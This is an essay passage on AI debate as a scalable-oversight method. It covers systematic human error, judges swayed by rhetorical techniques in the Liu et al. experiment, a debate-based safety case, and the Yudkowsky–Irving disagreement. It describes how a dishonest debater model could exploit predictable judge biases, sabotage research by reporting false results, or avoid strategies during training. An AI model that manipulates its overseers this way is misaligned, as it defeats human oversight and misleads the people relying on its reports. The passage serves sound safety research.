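| The wording misleads each person 55% of the time | 55% | 63% | 84% |

The first two rows have the same individual error rate, so a developer who tested one person at a time couldn't tell them apart. Voting almost eliminates the errors in the first row but doesn't reduce those in the second. In the last row it increases errors, because when more than half of people are wrong, a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer.

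The same contrast appears in machine learning. A neural network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. If the noise is spread evenly over the ten digits, the right digit gets about three of every 21 labels and each wrong digit gets two. But if all twenty noisy labels are the same wrong digit, the network will learn to answer with that digit.

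*Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling human judgment with signal detection theory to separate the two kinds of error in debate experiments. Psychologists use the theory to distinguish how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. For example, judges might spot 84% of real flaws and wrongly object to 16% of sound steps. If a confident tone makes them more reluctant to object, they might then spot only 50% of flaws and object to about 2% of sound steps. In the standard version of the theory, their threshold for objecting has moved but their ability to tell flaws from sound steps hasn't changed. A panel of 101 such judges would have caught nearly every flaw before the shift but would catch only half after it, and adding more judges wouldn't help.

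### Correct answers to the last questions

The theorems define the correct verdict as whatever the program returns when it consults the oracle, so they hold even if the human judgments the oracle represents are all wrong. Those judgments have to be right only when a developer wants to conclude that the contract is actually good.

A stable argument gives some protection, since scattered errors in the subclaims can't easily change its conclusion. The robust computations of Chen and colleagues give more, because their output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, whichever ones they are. Both help only when the argument already has this redundancy, and the contract doesn't have it.

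UK AISI's safety-case sketch and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic human error as a weak point for debate. The May 2025 post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the protocol to allow for it. The starting assumption is that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. The post then gives Bob a new power:

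1. Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as unreliable. The rule may mark at most a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate turns on a marked question, Bob replaces the person's answer with any answer he likes.

If Alice's claim is false and only human error supports it, Bob can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and correct the answers. If her claim is true, she must win even if Bob falsifies a fraction ε of the answers. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can therefore win exactly when she has an argument that survives any such set of errors.

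In the review of research on caffeine, the conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgments and would still hold if any 1,000 of them were wrong. If ε is 1% of these judgments, Bob can change 100 of them and an honest Alice still wins. In the contract example, the same ε would let him change half a million answers, although changing one is enough to overturn the conclusion.

Bob's rule covers every possible question, so he can't write it down. The post's solution, taken from cross-examination, is to use a saved copy of Bob as the rule. The copy decides whether to reject each question the debate reaches, and is reset after each decision so that earlier questions can't influence later decisions. The judge can check that the copy doesn't reject too much by testing it on randomly drawn questions, which takes no human time. However, the copy has to predict from the start which questions people will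 get wrong, before seeing where the debate is going. Building the rule gradually during the debate might help, but different branches can contain overlapping questions, and the post has no solution for this. It is also unclear what the protocol guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

### Which questions count

"A fraction ε of all questions" is well defined only if we specify how often each question comes up. We could use the questions people ordinarily face or the ones trained debaters end up asking, and these may have little in common.

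Perhaps one ordinary question in a thousand involves compound interest, and people get most of those wrong. These mistakes then affect less than 0.1% of their answers. But if Alice learned to turn every dispute into a question about compound interest, she would win nearly every time under the usual rules. Testing people on everyday questions would not reveal this weakness.

Bob's new power could stop her, because he may mark all the interest questions as unreliable. But if he measures the fraction against all the questions people are ever asked, he can do the same to any specialized subject. Caffeine studies surely account for less than 1% of those questions, so he could rewrite all 10,000 judgments in the review and defeat an honest Alice. One commenter on the post similarly argued that the questions relevant to any one computer program are a tiny share of those about all programs, so Bob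 could overrule every answer that matters.

Measuring against the questions that debaters actually ask avoids this, and a developer can collect those questions from the trained debaters. But the assumption then becomes much harder to believe, because Alice is trained to win, and she can do so dishonestly by steering the debate toward questions that people get wrong. A protocol could instead report uncertainty whenever the debaters' questions drift too far from familiar ones, but it would be useless if the problems that need AI advice always cause that much drift.

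The same commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers for comparison. The reply offered two methods. Where larger teams with more expertise and time give better answers, those answers can be used to check ordinary ones. Otherwise, developers could increase ε until the system stops making progress and then reduce it a little. The second method chooses ε according to whether the system makes progress, so it provides no evidence about how often people are wrong.

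### Answers that depend on how someone argued

An oracle receives only a question, so its answer can't depend on whether Alice sounded confident or spoke first. All the theorems assume the human judge behaves this way. The protocols are designed to make this assumption more realistic by showing the judge as little of the debate as possible. In the transcript check, the judge sees one entry and perhaps a few clauses. In prover-estimator debate, the evidence for the last claim comes from a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate, although that copy can still write persuasively.

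Experiments have mostly tested people who judge a whole debate. In studies from 2023 and 2024, debate usually helped. In one, non-experts who judged debates about a text they couldn't read answered questions with 88% accuracy. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models weaker than the debaters. These judges reached better verdicts with debate than with advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results on other tasks were mixed.

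*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) points out that earlier debate studies largely ignored judges with strong opinions. It tested debate on claims about which people already held firm beliefs, and debate still improved their judgments. However, the debaters in all these studies were not deliberately exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how rhetorical techniques affect human judges. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side described the scene, made its case and gave a rebuttal, using only facts from the story. Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions in which one side used a particular rhetorical technique. Each of the 369 participants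 judged one debate without having read the story, with a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Relied on what the judge had heard first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
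| Verbosity | Spoke at greater length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four combined | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Participants chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side used a technique, and 50% of the time when the other side did. The combined figure of 8.6 percentage points is about half this difference. The effect is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002), but there were too few participants to establish an effect for any single technique or to rank the techniques. The estimate for verbosity also combines the effects of style and content, because the longer speeches included an additional supporting reason.

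A shift of 8.6 points matters most on close questions. If 45% of people would get a question wrong without the shift, a panel of 101 returns the wrong answer about 16% of the time. With the shift, the individual error rate rises to 53.6% and the panel is wrong about 77% of the time. On a question that only 10% of people get wrong, the same shift would leave the panel almost perfectly reliable. A dishonest debater therefore has good reason to steer towards questions that divide people.

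Two other results are harder to interpret. Participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the same side always went first within each story, so the culprit may have been easier to identify in one pair of stories than in the other. Participants who correctly said which side was using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing the technique may have protected them, but they were asked about it after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been more likely to call a side biased if they had already rejected it.

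Of the 242 participants who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggest asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before deciding, as some courts and debating competitions do, but they haven't tested whether this works.

The experiment shows that people can be swayed in this way, but not how often trained debaters would do it. The researchers instructed the models to use each technique. They also tested every altered debate on six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away, so they selected debates that were likely to mislead. Participants were right only about half the time overall, which makes these debates close to the worst case for a judge. In the protocols with theorems, the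 person would see a single small claim instead of six speeches. That should leave less room for rhetoric, but this hypothesis needs its own experiment.

### Debaters that can predict the judge

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice and Bob use the same oracle as the judge, so they predict every human answer perfectly. The single-prover protocols also require Alice to know the oracle's answers. Li and colleagues require less of Bob, who can sample subclaims by their weights without predicting anything, but an honest Alice must still answer every subclaim she uses. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to produce estimates that Alice can't exploit.

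In the contract example, even very rare mispredictions can make an honest Alice lose the debate, so it matters how well models predict people. Liu and colleagues offer indirect evidence from a screening step that selected debates that had shifted at least one of the six models. On average, these debates shifted people in the same direction. But they didn't show people the debates that failed the screening, so the screening's contribution is unknown. They also note that some language model biases resemble human biases while others differ.

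Better prediction makes the theorems more applicable but doesn't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate. A model that predicts people perfectly will predict that they approve the 2% monthly charge. An honest Bob can use this prediction to attack the clause differently, perhaps by getting Alice to state the amount owed after a year, which a computer can check, while a dishonest Alice can use it to draft more clauses like this one. Which of them benefits more depends on whether the program gives Bob another way to challenge the clause, a choice the oracle model leaves to whoever writes the program.

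### Reducing large questions to small ones

Every protocol needs a rule or program that turns the original question into ones that people can answer. For a contract, it can list the clauses and pairs of clauses. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) gives an example that is harder to break down, a long AI-written report on public policy, which people can't grade if they don't understand the science or its implications. In a reading-comprehension test, a debater can quote the sentence that answers the question, but a policy report may have no such sentence.

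Every theorem requires this premise to hold at least in part. The protocols let Alice propose the decomposition, which saves the developer work, but someone must still specify what counts as a valid one. The physics debates of 2020 are discouraging evidence, because the arguments ended in claims that were short but not easy to judge.

Combining the judge's answers can be as hard as obtaining them. Ten tests of an AI system might each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If half of each test's failures come from a blind spot that all ten share, that chance is about one in twenty. A person could judge every test report correctly and still, by assuming independence, underestimate the chance by a factor of 500 million.

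*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this problem will be worse when AI systems do AI safety research. Systems that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes. Training also removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them. According to the version published as a post, existing protocols such as debate may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

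Prover-estimator debate guards against correlation by letting Bob assume the worst, for instance that all ten tests miss the same errors, but it doesn't determine how strong the correlation is.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues' safety-case sketch brings these premises together in a practical setting. An AI company wants to use a highly capable system for its own research, and the danger is that the system will sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The argument that this won't happen depends on four claims:

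1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
4. The company's use of the system can tolerate some errors.

The premises about people mainly support the second claim. If human answers reward the truth on the questions that come up, winning requires honesty; otherwise, a system can be excellent at debate and still be dishonest. The first claim has its own difficulty, since a model might avoid trying certain strategies during training. *Can we trust the judge* mentions one of the sketch's suggested safeguards, training Bob against a fixed Alice so that he keeps searching for flaws a person might miss. This makes Bob better at finding flaws, but the person still has to recognize them.

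Systematic error also weakens the fourth claim. A company running 10,000 experiments could probably survive 100 wrong results scattered among them. But if people are consistently too generous towards one kind of result, the 100 errors may all support the same false conclusion. Irving gives a plausible example. Many organizations plan to have AI systems do safety research and to check the results through scalable oversight, but people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work.

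The sketch is best read as a list of claims that someone would have to establish, and it is presented that way, with open problems attached. A study like that of Liu and colleagues therefore doesn't refute it, but does show that the second claim needs evidence from judges facing debaters who are trying to mislead them.

### The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Irving

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of human extinction from AI, is far more pessimistic. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate between Yudkowsky and Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. 80,000 Hours introduces Irving as cofounder and chief scientist of Resolution, a new organization working on aligning superintelligence. The two began by taking turns stating beliefs the other might reject, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first said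 that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot align superintelligent systems, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Yudkowsky's strongest argument about human oversight, from earlier writing, is that people are easy to fool and manipulate, and that their errors as raters are regular and predictable. A system that optimizes for their approval therefore learns the errors too. Averaging over more raters doesn't help, for the reason given in the table of panels, and a more capable system finds the errors faster. If this is right, the problem is already present in the computation that debate is meant to speed up.

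Irving accepts that systematic bias is a big issue and can break the argument at that point. The strongest case for Irving's side is that the protocol can take over some of the burden from people, as it does by letting Bob overrule unreliable answers. The regularity of human errors, which worries Yudkowsky, could even help. If the debaters have limited computing power, Bob can reject only sets of questions with an efficient description, and "anything about compound interest" has one. Irregular errors would be harder for him to mark, but also harder for Alice to exploit.

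For this to work, Bob has to know about the error, want to expose it, and be able to mark it without exceeding his limit. Yudkowsky's argument applies mainly to the limit, because optimization may push so many of the debaters' questions into regions where people fail that no small ε covers them. A developer could measure part of this today by training debaters, collecting the questions on which their debates end, and having expert teams spend days on a sample that ordinary judges answered in minutes. Where even the expert teams can't find the right answer, this method can't estimate ε, and the two sides can rely only on their expectations.
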